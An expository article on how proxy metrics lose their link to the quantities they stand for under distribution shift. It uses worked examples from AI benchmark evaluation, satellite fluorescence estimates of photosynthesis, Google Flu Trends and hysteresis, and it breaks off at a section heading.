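# When proxy metrics stop tracking their targets under distribution shift in AI evaluation

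## Proxies, targets and distribution shift

A proxy metric is a quantity that people measure in place of one they care about but cannot easily observe. Doctors have used CD4 white blood cell counts as a proxy for mortality from AIDS, and online services use the variety of content that users consume as a proxy for how often they will visit in the long run. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples.

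AI evaluation depends heavily on proxies. Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also train language models against reward models, which learn from people's preference judgements to score outputs. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and reward signals as one measurement problem because either can improve while the property it is meant to measure remains uncertain.

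People usually trust a proxy because of an earlier comparison. Somebody measured the proxy and the target together on a set of cases, found that they were correlated, and from then on measured only the proxy. That comparison is evidence about similar cases, but later cases may be different.

### Divergence, noise and offsets

Let Y be the target and M the proxy. The calibration population, P, contains the cases used to establish how M relates to Y. The population of use, Q, contains the cases on which people later read only M. P and Q may differ in date, place or user group, or only in which version of a system produced the outputs. Distribution shift is any difference between P and Q in the joint distribution of inputs, proxy and target.

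Under P, an analyst fits a function f that turns a proxy reading into a prediction of the target. The natural choice is the average of Y among the cases in P with that reading. Divergence is the average amount by which the prediction misses under Q:

D = mean over Q of ( f(M) − Y )

A positive D means that the proxy overrates the cases in Q on average. Fitting makes the same average zero over P, so good agreement on the calibration data is no evidence about D. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies the same criterion, with the sign reversed, to language models that grade other models' answers. A calibration carries over to a new system if the mean of Y − f is zero for that system.

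Random noise averages out as tasks are added, but divergence stays the same size. Suppose M records whether a software patch passes its automated tests, Y is 1 if a human reviewer accepts the patch and 0 if not, and f assigns 0.72 to every passing patch. Then f is off for every passing patch, because Y is always 0 or 1, but these errors cancel over many patches. The standard error of an acceptance share near 30% is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 independent tasks and about 0.46 points with 10,000.

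A constant, known offset is also harmless. If a scale adds two kilograms to every reading, calibration under P subtracts them, and the corrected reading is right under Q too. D contains only the error that calibration did not remove.

Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026), in *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*, put these components into one formula. They consider many domains, such as experiments or time periods, and model the gap between the proxy estimate and the direct estimate in domain k as a normal variable with mean ρ and variance γ² + σₖ². The term ρ is the average bias, which an analyst can estimate from past domains and subtract. The term σₖ² is sampling noise, which shrinks as the samples grow. The term γ² is the spread of the bias across domains, and more data within a domain does not reduce it. It describes only the kind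 of variation seen in past domains, and Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues concede that their adjustment cannot correct for a new domain unlike any earlier one.

### Level, ranking and effect

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats validity as a property of the inference drawn from a score, not of the score itself. On this account, a conclusion follows from a measurement and a set of assumptions, and stronger conclusions need more assumptions. In AI evaluation, the conclusion is usually about a level ("reviewers will accept half of this assistant's patches"), a ranking ("assistant A is better than assistant B") or an effect ("this change to A will raise acceptance by five points").

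The claims can come apart. Take two invented coding assistants and a team of reviewers that is new to both:

| System | Acceptance predicted from tests | Actual acceptance | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Assistant B | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Assistant A with retries | 55% | 35% | 20 points |

Both level claims fail, by 15 and 10 points, but the ranking of A above B holds. The developer then lets A resubmit each patch until the tests pass. The prediction rises by five points, but actual acceptance does not change because the extra passes come from patches that pass the tests but are not accepted. The effect claim therefore fails, although A still beats B. This is a Goodhart effect, in which optimising on a proxy causes it to lose its association with the target.

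The true gap between two systems equals the predicted gap minus the difference between their divergences. For A and B that is 10 − (15 − 10) = 5 points, and for the retry feature it is 5 − (20 − 15) = 0. An error that is the same for every system cancels out of comparisons, so claims about levels can be wrong while rankings and effects are still right. An accurate average doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking either. If reviewers accepted 44% of A's patches and 46% of B's, the average over the two assistants would be exactly the predicted 45%, but the predicted ranking would be wrong.

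Claims about an intervention's effect deserve the most suspicion, because the intervention may change the relation between the proxy and the target. A proxy used to judge such an effect is called a surrogate, and statisticians have formal criteria for one. Landesberg and Narayan cite the "surrogate paradox" from medicine, in which an intervention improves a proxy that correlates with the target but still harms the target. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the corresponding point about decisions. A predictor may forecast outcomes accurately even when there is no evidence that allocating opportunities by its scores would improve those outcomes.

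For effects, too, noise and misalignment are separate. Tripuraneni and colleagues rate a proxy by the correlation, across many experiments, between the measured effect on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome. That correlation equals

corr(true effect on target, true effect on proxy) / √(1 + v/V)

where v is the noise variance of the measured proxy effect and V is the variance of the true proxy effects across experiments. A larger experiment drives v towards zero and leaves the numerator alone. The formula also presupposes that the next experiment comes from the same population as the past ones, which Tripuraneni and colleagues call a strong assumption. In the notation above, they assume that Q resembles P.

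### Construct validity

Y may be the wrong thing to predict, although we have so far assumed it is the right one. Construct validity is whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure, a definition that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) takes from psychological testing. The idea developed around traits such as personality, which nobody can verify directly, and "reasoning" in language models can't be verified directly either.

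Mukundan and colleagues describe an employer who uses a model to predict how long applicants would stay in a job and treats a short predicted stay as a sign of poor diligence. Retention also depends on working conditions and outside offers, so the model would not measure diligence even if it had zero divergence for retention in every firm that used it. D cannot reveal this kind of failure because it compares the prediction with the recorded Y, which is the wrong quantity.

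A scoring rule can cause the same problem. ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, gives each picture one label and counts a prediction as correct if that label is among the model's five guesses. As Freiesleben and Zezulka point out, a model gets full marks if its guesses are the right breed of dog, "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". It gets no marks for five plausible guesses about a picture of a dog in a street if the official label is not among them.

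Researchers can look for such failures by checking whether the tasks cover every important part of the concept (content validity), or whether scores correlate with scores on tests of similar concepts and not with scores on tests of different ones (convergent and discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) uses such correlations to question BBQ, whose accuracy score is meant to measure bias. BBQ's ranking of models is closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. This casts doubt on BBQ's validity without disproving it. Agreement with other bias benchmarks would not have proved it valid either, since indicators can agree because they share a bias, as Mukundan and colleagues note. Ulurmak and Kurban observe that a benchmark can also reproduce the same score every time and still miss much of the concept. They treat construct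 validity as something to judge from several kinds of evidence rather than as a single yes-or-no question.

Failure on transfer is a different fault, in which the measure captures the concept under P but the relation between M and Y no longer holds under Q. New target measurements from Q can repair this fault, whereas no amount of retention data will make retention a measure of diligence. The two faults can be hard to separate in practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka say that people often treat the step from one benchmark to others and the step from benchmarks to the concept as a single inference, although the first rests mainly on data and the second mainly on argument.

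### Covariate shift and concept shift

Let X be what the analyst records about the kind of case, such as task length. Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, so P(X) ≠ Q(X), but the relation of the target Y to the proxy M within each kind of case stays the same, so P(Y | M, X) = Q(Y | M, X). Under concept shift, that relation changes. Usage varies. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), for example, uses "covariate drift" for any change in the mix and "pure covariate drift" for a change in the mix when the relation does not change.

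In an invented example, a coding assistant passes its automated tests on 60% of short tasks and 60% of long ones. Reviewers accept 80% of the passing patches on short tasks and 40% on long ones, and they reject every patch that fails. During calibration, 80% of the tasks are short, so reviewers accept 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 72% of passing patches. They therefore accept patches on 0.6 × 0.72 = 43.2% of all tasks. The fitted rule is f(pass) = 0.72 and f(fail) = 0.

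Users then bring longer work, and the mix of short and long tasks shifts from 80/20 to 20/80. The assistant and the reviewers stay the same. The share of passing patches that reviewers accept falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%, so accepted work falls by a third, from 43.2% to 28.8% of tasks. The pass rate is still 60%, so the prediction is still 43.2%, and D is 14.4 points.

Even before the mix changed, the single figure of 72% was 8 points too low for short tasks and 32 points too high for long ones. These errors cancelled exactly at the old mix (0.8 × 8 = 0.2 × 32) but not at the new one. An analyst who had recorded task length could have fitted separate rates of 80% and 40%, applied them to the new mix and correctly predicted 28.8% without any new reviewer verdicts.

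In an example of concept shift, the mix stays at 80/20, but reviewers become stricter about short tasks and accept 50% of passing patches there instead of 80%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which someone moves the threshold for a positive label and the same inputs receive different labels. Acceptance of passing patches is now 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 48%, and accepted work is again 28.8%. Separate rates by length do not help this time, because the rate for short tasks is out of date.

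| Situation | Short tasks in mix | Passing short patches accepted | Accepted work | Predicted from tests | Predicted from tests and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 80% | 80% | 43.2% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Covariate shift | 20% | 80% | 28.8% | 43.2% | 28.8% |
| Concept shift | 80% | 50% | 28.8% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 28.8% |

Pass rates and total accepted work are identical in the covariate and concept rows. In either case, an analyst who didn't record length would see acceptance of passing patches drop from 72% to 48%, and might well blame the reviewers when only the workload had changed. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, analyse how a change in the distribution of an unobserved variable can appear in the observed data as covariate shift, concept shift or both. Whether a change counts as covariate or concept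 shift therefore depends partly on which variables the analyst recorded. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, suggest looking for additional variables that make the relation stable again.

When the task mix and the reviewers' standard both change, the share of the fall attributed to each depends on which change is counted first. In the last row, accepted work falls by 18 points. Counting the change of mix first attributes 14.4 points to the mix and 3.6 to the stricter reviewers, while counting the reviewers first attributes 14.4 to them and 3.6 to the mix. Cai and colleagues, who study falls in the accuracy of predictive models, avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new relations on a shared mix, which gives most weight to kinds of case common in both populations. Here, their weighting yields an even split between short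 and long tasks. On that mix, accepted work is 36% under the old standard and 27% under the new one, so the reviewers account for 9 points and the changes of mix for the other 9.

The comparison works only for kinds of cases that occur in both populations. If users start asking for migrations that span several code repositories, and the calibration set contained none, there is no old acceptance rate to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined under such a mismatch and cannot be estimated from any sample. The 72% figure would still produce a prediction for every migration that passed its tests, but the calibration data would not support that prediction.

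## Decoupling in satellite measurements and flu forecasts

Decoupling is a weakening, loss or reversal of the association between a proxy and its target. It is usually hard to document, because people adopt a proxy when they cannot keep measuring the target. Photosynthesis is an exception. Satellites measure a proxy for it over most of the world's land, and ecologists can check the readings against measurements from towers on the ground.

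### Fluorescence as a proxy for photosynthesis

The target is gross primary production (GPP), the carbon that vegetation fixes by photosynthesis. The best estimates come from eddy covariance, a technique that uses instruments on towers to measure the net exchange of carbon dioxide between vegetation and the air. Researchers then use a simple model to separate photosynthesis from respiration. Pierrat, Magney and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal remote sensing*, note that towers are plentiful in temperate forests and farmland but scarce in drylands, tropical forests and boreal forests, and that the technique works only on flat terrain. Satellites also cover the regions and terrain that towers miss.

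The proxy is sun-induced chlorophyll fluorescence (SIF), a faint red and near-infrared light that leaves emit in sunshine. Chlorophyll that has absorbed light can pass the energy on to photosynthesis, lose it as heat or re-emit it as fluorescence. Because fluorescence comes from the photosynthetic machinery, it may reflect how fast photosynthesis is running. Canopy greenness mainly reflects how much leaf there is, and a leaf can be green without photosynthesizing.

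Pierrat and colleagues write the target and the proxy as two products:

GPP = PAR × fPAR × LUE

SIF = PAR × fPAR × φF × f_esc

- PAR is photosynthetically active radiation, the sunlight at wavelengths that plants can use.
- fPAR is the fraction of that light that chlorophyll absorbs, so PAR × fPAR is the absorbed light.
- LUE is light-use efficiency, the fraction of the absorbed light that goes into photosynthesis.
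- φF is the fluorescence yield, the fraction of the absorbed light that chlorophyll re-emits.
- f_esc is the escape fraction, the share of the emitted fluorescence that gets out of the canopy to a sensor.

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the absorbed light:

GPP / SIF = LUE / (φF × f_esc)

Multiplying SIF by a fixed conversion factor gives the right GPP only while LUE stays proportional to φF × f_esc.

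LUE and φF can move in opposite directions without anyone noticing. Suppose that between early spring and July, absorbed light rises tenfold, LUE falls by a fifth, φF rises by a fifth and f_esc stays the same. GPP then rises eightfold and SIF twelvefold. A plot of GPP against SIF would show both rising, but using early spring's conversion factor to estimate July's GPP from SIF would overestimate it by half.

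### The shared season

Logarithms turn the products into sums. Log SIF and log GPP each consist of a shared part, the log of absorbed light, plus a part of their own. In a simplified version, let M = S + a and Y = S + b. S is a seasonal component with variance 9. The terms a and b are anomalies, meaning departures from the usual value for the time of year, and each has variance 1. All three average zero and are independent of one another. M and Y then have a variance of 10 each and a covariance of 9, so

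corr(M, Y) = 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.9

Subtracting S from both M and Y leaves only a and b, whose correlation is 0. Even if every anomaly in M came with an equal and opposite anomaly in Y, the covariance would be 9 − 1 = 8 and the overall correlation would still be 0.8.

In this example, the date predicts Y better than the proxy M does. The best linear prediction of Y from M is 0.9 × M, which has a mean squared error of 10 × (1 − 0.81) = 1.9. Ignoring M and always predicting the usual value for the date has a mean squared error of 1. So a correlation of 0.9 over the year is no evidence that M can pick out an unusually poor July.

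Researchers disagree about how much the anomalies of real SIF and real GPP have in common. *Heatwave breaks down the linearity between sun-induced fluorescence and gross primary production* (Martini, Sakowska and colleagues, 2022) describes two camps. One holds that SIF carries information about physiology as well as canopy structure. The other holds that structure mostly explains the relation between SIF and GPP, in which case SIF would measure little more than absorbed light.

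### Evergreen forests in spring

Conifer forests are a good place to look for a difference, because the needles stay green all winter while photosynthesis shuts down. Before satellite SIF became available in 2011, researchers relied mainly on vegetation indices, which combine reflected light at several wavelengths into a greenness score. These indices can stand in for fPAR but barely respond to short-term changes in LUE. This limitation matters less in deciduous forests, where the leaves come and go with photosynthesis.

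*Satellite chlorophyll fluorescence measurements reveal large-scale decoupling of photosynthesis and greenness dynamics* (Walther, Voigt and colleagues, 2016) compared the two proxies over northern forests from 2007 to 2011. SIF came from the GOME-2 satellite instrument and greenness from the Enhanced Vegetation Index (EVI). After removing snowy pixels, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each year's rise and fall and dated the start of the season to the point where the curve begins to climb.

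In deciduous broadleaf forest, the SIF and EVI start dates for the growing season agreed. In evergreen forest north of 50° N, the SIF season started about 30 days before the EVI season. When the SIF season started, the air was only 1 to 3 °C and snow still covered roughly half the ground. The EVI season did not start until the air reached about 9 °C. EVI also declined a week or two too early in autumn, making its growing season about five weeks shorter than SIF's. Modelled GPP tracked SIF.

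Greenness fails as a proxy here. An analyst who calibrated it in deciduous forest and applied it to conifers would miss about a month of photosynthesis every spring. The remedy is to record the forest type and calibrate each type separately, as with short and long coding tasks.

The same data are relevant to the dispute over whether SIF measures only absorbed light. If it did, it should follow EVI × PAR, which approximates absorbed light. In the evergreen forests, the two had clearly different seasonal courses, and EVI × PAR declined much earlier in autumn. Walther and colleagues conclude that SIF over these forests contains substantial information about φF.

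The size of the lag depends on the index. NDVI, an older greenness index, began to rise much closer to when SIF did, though its record was noisier. The GPP figures are also indirect, because they came from machine-learning models that use satellite data to extend tower estimates to the whole globe. However, studies at individual sites found that buds burst and chlorophyll accumulated about a month after photosynthesis began, which supports a lag of that length.

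### The ratio of GPP to SIF through the year

SIF also has a seasonal problem. In *Seasonal changes in GPP/SIF ratios and their climatic determinants* (2021), Chen, Mao and colleagues calculated the GPP/SIF ratio across the Northern Hemisphere for each month of the growing season. They used four SIF products from different satellite sensors, rescaled SIF and GPP to run from 0 to 1, and averaged each month's ratio over several years.

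Over most of the hemisphere, the ratio rose to a peak in June or July and fell to its lowest in September or October. This hump was largest in boreal and arctic regions, smaller in temperate ones and absent in the tropics. It appeared in almost every vegetation type, including evergreen conifers, whose leaf area changes little over the year. The only consistent exception was evergreen broadleaf forest. All four SIF products showed the overall pattern, so a fault in a single sensor probably doesn't explain it.

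A single conversion factor for the whole year would therefore underestimate GPP in midsummer and overestimate it in autumn. These errors could cancel in the annual total, but they would remain in estimates for a single season and in comparisons between a region measured in July and another measured in October.

The ratio of GPP to SIF can vary even when a calibration still holds. Suppose GPP = 2 × SIF − 1 in every month. A SIF of 1 goes with a GPP of 1, and a SIF of 4 goes with a GPP of 7, so the ratio rises from 1 to 1.75 although the relation never changes. An analyst who fitted the line with its intercept would make no error in either month. Chen and colleagues recognise that an intercept or a curve could affect the ratio. They found that a straight line fitted the monthly data about as well as a curve in boreal and temperate areas, but a straight line can still have an intercept. However,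 the same SIF reading sometimes corresponds to a different GPP in spring than in autumn, and a fixed line cannot account for that.

So the hump is strong evidence against a constant conversion factor and weaker evidence against a fitted line. The hump also depends on modelled GPP. Chen and colleagues averaged two products, one that uses machine learning to extend tower data and one from a light-use-efficiency model that runs on satellite and climate data. Each product gave a hump on its own, but a seasonal error shared by both models would look the same as a change in the plants.

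### A reversal during a heatwave

Martini and colleagues avoided modelled global GPP by working at one site, an open woodland at Majadas de Tiétar in western Spain. From 2 to 6 August 2018, Saharan air brought daily maximum temperatures averaging 43.2 °C. The grass had already died back, so only the holm oaks were still photosynthesising. Martini and colleagues pointed a spectrometer at the crown of one oak, took GPP from an eddy-covariance tower and clipped fluorescence sensors to leaves on a neighbouring tree. They also corrected SIF for the escape fraction.

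They then compared the heatwave with the eight days before it, using rank correlations of hourly values:

| Level of measurement | 25 July to 1 August | 2 to 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Canopy: GPP and SIF | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| Leaf: photochemical yield and fluorescence yield | 0.64 | −0.61 |

Photochemical yield is the share of absorbed light that drives photosynthesis. Hourly fluorescence and photosynthesis were positively correlated before the heatwave and negatively correlated during it.

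The reason lies in how leaves protect themselves. Absorbed energy has three ways out, so the shares going to photosynthesis (φP), fluorescence (φF) and heat (φH) add up to 1, and any changes in them add up to 0:

ΔφF = −ΔφP − ΔφH

Under ordinary strong light, a stressed leaf releases its excess energy as heat through nonphotochemical quenching. If heat loss rises by more than photosynthesis falls, fluorescence also falls, so fluorescence and photosynthesis correlate positively. If heat loss rises by less than photosynthesis falls, the remaining energy leaves as fluorescence, and the correlation turns negative. In the holm oaks, quenching levelled off in the afternoons of the heatwave while photosynthesis kept falling.

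Leaf area and chlorophyll had barely changed, so absorbed light cannot explain the reversal. Martini and colleagues take this as evidence that SIF carries physiological information. But the same physiological response can raise or lower SIF, depending on how much quenching capacity is left.

The reversal occurred between hours within the heatwave. Between the two periods, midday GPP fell by 32% and SIF per unit of incoming light fell by 64%, so SIF correctly indicated that the heat had reduced photosynthesis, but its drop was twice as large. Two greenness indices rose slightly. SIF was therefore a better guide than greenness to whether the heatwave had hurt the trees, though it would have misled an ecologist about which hours were worst.

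An analyst who records only tree species and leaf area would see a concept shift. Recording heat loss as well would remove much of it. The photochemical reflectance index (PRI), which responds to the pigments that regulate quenching, correlated with GPP at 0.86 across both periods combined. But adding a variable in this way, as Cai and colleagues suggest, requires calibration data that include the extreme conditions. Martini and colleagues also found that a leading computer model of fluorescence did not reproduce the levels of quenching they measured.

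These results come from one site over five days. The spectrometer measured a single crown while the tower sampled the surrounding woodland, and SIF was noisier during the heatwave because the signal was weaker. The leaf sensors, which used a different technique, showed the reversal more clearly, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of the spectrometer.

Experiments on other plants gave similar results. *Relationship between Photosynthetic CO2 Assimilation and Chlorophyll Fluorescence for Winter Wheat* (2023) describes a month of progressive drought in which photochemical yield fell from 0.42 to 0.21 while fluorescence yield rose from 0.024 to 0.062. By the accounting above, the share of energy lost as heat rose by about 0.17, so heat loss can keep rising while fluorescence and photosynthesis diverge. *Solar‐Induced Fluorescence Does Not Track Photosynthetic Carbon Assimilation Following Induced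 Stomatal Closure* reports an experiment in which researchers made leaves close their stomata, the pores through which carbon dioxide enters. Leaf fluorescence then had no significant relationship with photosynthesis. The researchers suggest that the close relationship seen from satellites could come from a shared driver such as chlorophyll content.

### Dry spells

If a shared driver accounts for much of the satellite correlation, the correlation should shrink when researchers remove the seasonal cycle. Zhao, Paschalis and colleagues (2026), in *Limited capability of current satellite solar-induced chlorophyll fluorescence reconstructions*, did this with data from 103 eddy-covariance towers. When they converted GPP and SIF to standardised anomalies (departures from normal, measured in standard deviations), the association became considerably weaker across a wide range of biomes.

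They trace the loss to periods of dry soil and dry air. Plants respond to drought by closing their stomata, which reduces photosynthesis, but the fluorescence yield in the satellite data did not fall with it. GPP estimates based on these data are therefore increasingly too high as a dry spell continues. The divergence D is positive and grows during the drought, so an estimate of D from the first dry week would be too small for the fourth.

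Zhao and colleagues tested SIF reconstructions, which are estimates. Some satellites sample SIF only along scattered tracks, so researchers train machine-learning models on those samples to fill in the rest of the map. GOSIF, one of Chen and colleagues' four products, is made this way. These reconstructions are proxies for SIF, which is itself a proxy for GPP.

The reconstruction may have failed to track SIF, or SIF may have failed to track the drought. A model can learn the normal seasonal course of SIF very well and still miss how SIF changes in an unusually dry week. If that happened here, direct measurements might have shown the drought when the reconstruction did not. The result is therefore good evidence against using current reconstructions to monitor drought, but weaker evidence about fluorescence itself.

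Direct measurements from a semiarid grassland in south-eastern Arizona are more favourable. *Proximal Measurements of Solar-Induced Fluorescence and Surface Reflectance Capture Seasonal Productivity* (Wang, Scott and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from sensors above the canopy with tower GPP in 2019 and 2020. 2020 had a wet spring followed by an extreme summer drought, during which deep-rooted shrubs took over from the grasses. Over both years, SIF explained 77% of the variance in two-weekly GPP. NIRvP, which multiplies a greenness index by incoming light, explained 79%, so SIF had no overall advantage.

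The advantage appeared in the transition from the wet spring to the drought:

| Proxy, 2020 transition | Variance in GPP explained | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| SIF | 82% | 0% |
| PRI | 80% | 20% |
| NIRvP | 65% | 19% |

Here SIF tracked GPP through a severe drought with no average bias, and greenness was again the worse proxy. Similarly, *Relationship between fluorescence yield and photochemical yield under water stress* (2018) notes that SIF and GPP varied consistently during the 2012 drought in the US Great Plains.

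The grassland result can be partly reconciled with the others. GPP fell steadily from spring into the drought, and two quantities that both decline for months will correlate even if their shorter fluctuations do not, as M and Y did in the shared-season example. The correlation with light-use efficiency (LUE) is harder to explain this way, because dividing by absorbed light removes the main shared driver. SIF adjusted for the total light reflected by the surface explained 69% of the variance in LUE over two-week periods.

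Timescale probably also explains part of the disagreement. Martini and colleagues used hourly values, while Wang and colleagues averaged over two weeks. Pierrat and colleagues report that the fluorescence and photosynthetic yields tend to move together over longer periods and larger areas, but that towers have recorded them diverging under heat, cold, drought and very strong light. A proxy that is good enough for a fortnightly drought bulletin could therefore still fail to identify the worst hour of an afternoon.

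The sensor's distance from the plants also matters. The favourable figures came from sensors a few metres above the grass. The best satellite SIF product reached an R² of only 0.51 against the tower observations, according to TranSpread's *Better drought monitoring for dryland ecosystems* (2026), a press release about the grassland study.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity in the United States, using people's searches as the proxy. The target was the proportion of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compile from a network of clinics called ILINet and publish with a delay of one to two weeks.

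Google's developers took 50 million common search queries and picked about 40 whose weekly counts best matched past CDC figures. They tested the model on a season they had held out, and it did about as well there as on the seasons used for fitting. But *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) points out that the five years of data contained only ordinary seasonal flu. Many of the 50 million queries will rise every winter for reasons unrelated to flu; the developers had to throw out searches about high-school basketball, for example. Testing on the held-out season could not expose such queries, because it was also a winter flu season.

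The H1N1 pandemic then arrived in the spring of 2009. Cook and colleagues, who worked at Google and the CDC, compared the original model with ILINet before and during the pandemic:

| Period | Correlation with ILINet | Root mean square error (percentage points of visits) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.906 | 0.6 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.290 | 0.8 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.916 | 2.3 |
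| Whole pandemic period, March to December 2009 | 0.912 | 1.8 |

The correlation for the whole pandemic period showed no problem because the second wave, which was much larger than the first, dominated it. The correlation recovered in the second wave because the model got the timing right, including the week of the peak. But its estimates were far too low, with an error almost four times that of the years before. In the first wave, the correlation was poor and the error was only slightly larger than in earlier years, because flu activity varied over a narrower range.

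Nearly half of the original model's search volume concerned complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and people made fewer of these searches during the pandemic than the earlier relation implied. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still matched ILINet closely. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer, and that in the first weeks of the pandemic they may have gone to the doctor with milder symptoms, which would have changed the CDC's figure rather than the searches. They do not claim to know which of these factors mattered most.

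That last possibility arises because ILINet is itself a proxy. It counts visits for flu-like symptoms, and *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States* (Ortiz, Zhou and colleagues, 2011) notes that influenza-like illness does not necessarily correlate with infection by influenza viruses. Google Flu Trends was therefore a proxy for a proxy, like the SIF reconstructions.

Google released an updated model in September 2009 that used about 160 queries, most of them about flu symptoms. Cook and colleagues report a correlation of 0.945 for the first wave, but Google had trained the model on data from that wave, so the figure measures fit rather than forecasting accuracy. The second wave was a fairer test because most of it came after the training data ended, and the correlation for that wave was 0.985.

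The original model's estimates had been too low in 2009, but the updated model's were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. No constant correction could have fixed both errors. *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* (2014) reports that the updated model also placed the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, after which Google recalibrated it again.

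The cause of the overestimates is disputed. *Social media*, a 2021 review of outbreak surveillance, gives two explanations: heavy news coverage of flu led healthy people to search for it, and the model could not distinguish flu from illnesses with similar symptoms. News coverage could plausibly explain a bad month in the 2012–13 season, but it is a poor explanation for two years of almost continuous overestimates that began well before that season.

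Google had also been changing its search engine. In June 2011 it announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if the amount of flu stayed the same. The first came about two months before the long run of overestimates, which is consistent with this explanation. But Google never published the full list of queries, and outsiders could not rerun the model to check.

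The time of year was a strong predictor here too. A forecast that combined it with CDC figures from a couple of weeks earlier had an average error about a third smaller than that of Google Flu Trends. Adding the Google estimates to that forecast reduced the error to about half that of Google Flu Trends alone. The searches contained information about flu that the CDC's delayed figures lacked, and it became useful once recent values of the target were available to correct the search-based estimates.

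Researchers also disagreed about how far the failure generalises. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues wrote in *Twitter* (2014), an exchange with Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, that the problems of Google Flu Trends were not inherent to research with big data. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

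## Hysteresis and other ways a reading depends on history

The same SIF reading can correspond to one level of photosynthesis in spring and another in autumn. A relation shows hysteresis if the target's value at a given proxy reading depends on the path by which the proxy reached it. On a plot of the target Y against the proxy M, the points follow one curve as M rises and another as it falls, so a full cycle forms a loop.

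A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C has hysteresis. At 20 °C, the heating is on if the room has been warming up from 19 °C and off if it has been cooling down from 21 °C, so the temperature alone doesn't show whether the heating is on.

### Curves, lags and drift

A relation can be curved without hysteresis. If Y = M², a straight line fits badly, but the points follow the same curve whether M is rising or falling, so fitting that curve removes the error.

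A time lag also produces a loop when Y is plotted against M. Suppose M follows a cycle of length T, M = sin(2πt/T), and Y repeats it τ days later. When M passes through zero, Y is −sin(2πτ/T) on the way up and +sin(2πτ/T) on the way down. With a lag of 10 days and a cycle of 365 days, these values are −0.17 and +0.17. If the cycle took ten years, they would be −0.017 and +0.017. The loop shrinks as the cycle slows because M changes less during the lag, whereas the thermostat's loop stays the same size however slowly the room warms. An analyst can't slow the seasons to test for this difference, but can shift one series by τ days and see whether the loop closes.

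Drift is a change in the relation between a reading and its target that does not reverse. As a kitchen scale's spring weakens over the years, the scale gives higher and higher readings for the same bag of flour and never returns to its original calibration. Drift therefore makes last year's calibration out of date, whereas under hysteresis that calibration still works for an analyst who knows which branch a reading is on.

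Loops often appear because a variable is missing from the plot. Let Y = g(M, S), where S is a state of the system that nobody recorded. Each pair of M and S gives only one value of Y, but if S is lower while M rises than while it falls, a plot of Y against M alone shows two values of Y for the same reading of M. In the thermostat, S is the position of the switch.

The switch has memory, since at 20 °C it can stay in either position indefinitely. A loop can also appear without memory. In northern forests, the days are about equally long on 21 April and 21 August, but August is much warmer. If a plant responded instantly to both light and temperature, its response plotted against day length would still form a loop, because temperature lags day length. In either case, an analyst who did not record S would see a concept shift between the two halves of the cycle, and recording S would remove it.

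### A pooled fit with two branches

Suppose a proxy M rises to a peak each year and then falls. At M = 5, the target is 4 on the way up and 6 on the way down. An analyst who pools equal numbers of rising and falling cases fits f(5) = 5. The divergence D is zero over the year, although the prediction is 1 too high for every rising case and 1 too low for every falling one.

To check the fit, the analyst then measures the target on a new sample, all of it taken on the way up. The estimate of D is +1 whether the sample has 50 cases or 50,000. Subtracting it gives a prediction of 4, which is right until the peak and 2 too low afterwards, twice the error of the original prediction.

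| Cases used for calibration | Prediction at M = 5 | D on the way up | D on the way down | D over the full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches equally | 5 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Way up only | 4 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Way down only | 6 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

Hysteresis can also make a proxy rank two fields in the wrong order. Suppose that, over the middle range of readings, the target Y equals M − 1 when the reading M is rising and M + 1 when it is falling. M then ranks two fields correctly if both are rising. But a rising field with a reading of 5.5 has a target of 4.5, while a falling field with a reading of 5 has a target of 6, so M ranks the rising field higher even though its target is lower.

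In this case, the analyst can easily correct for hysteresis by taking two readings a week apart to see whether the proxy is rising or falling, then fitting a separate curve for each direction. This works less well if the proxy reverses partway, as it might when a cold spell interrupts spring, because the target may then follow neither curve.

### Temperature in spring and autumn

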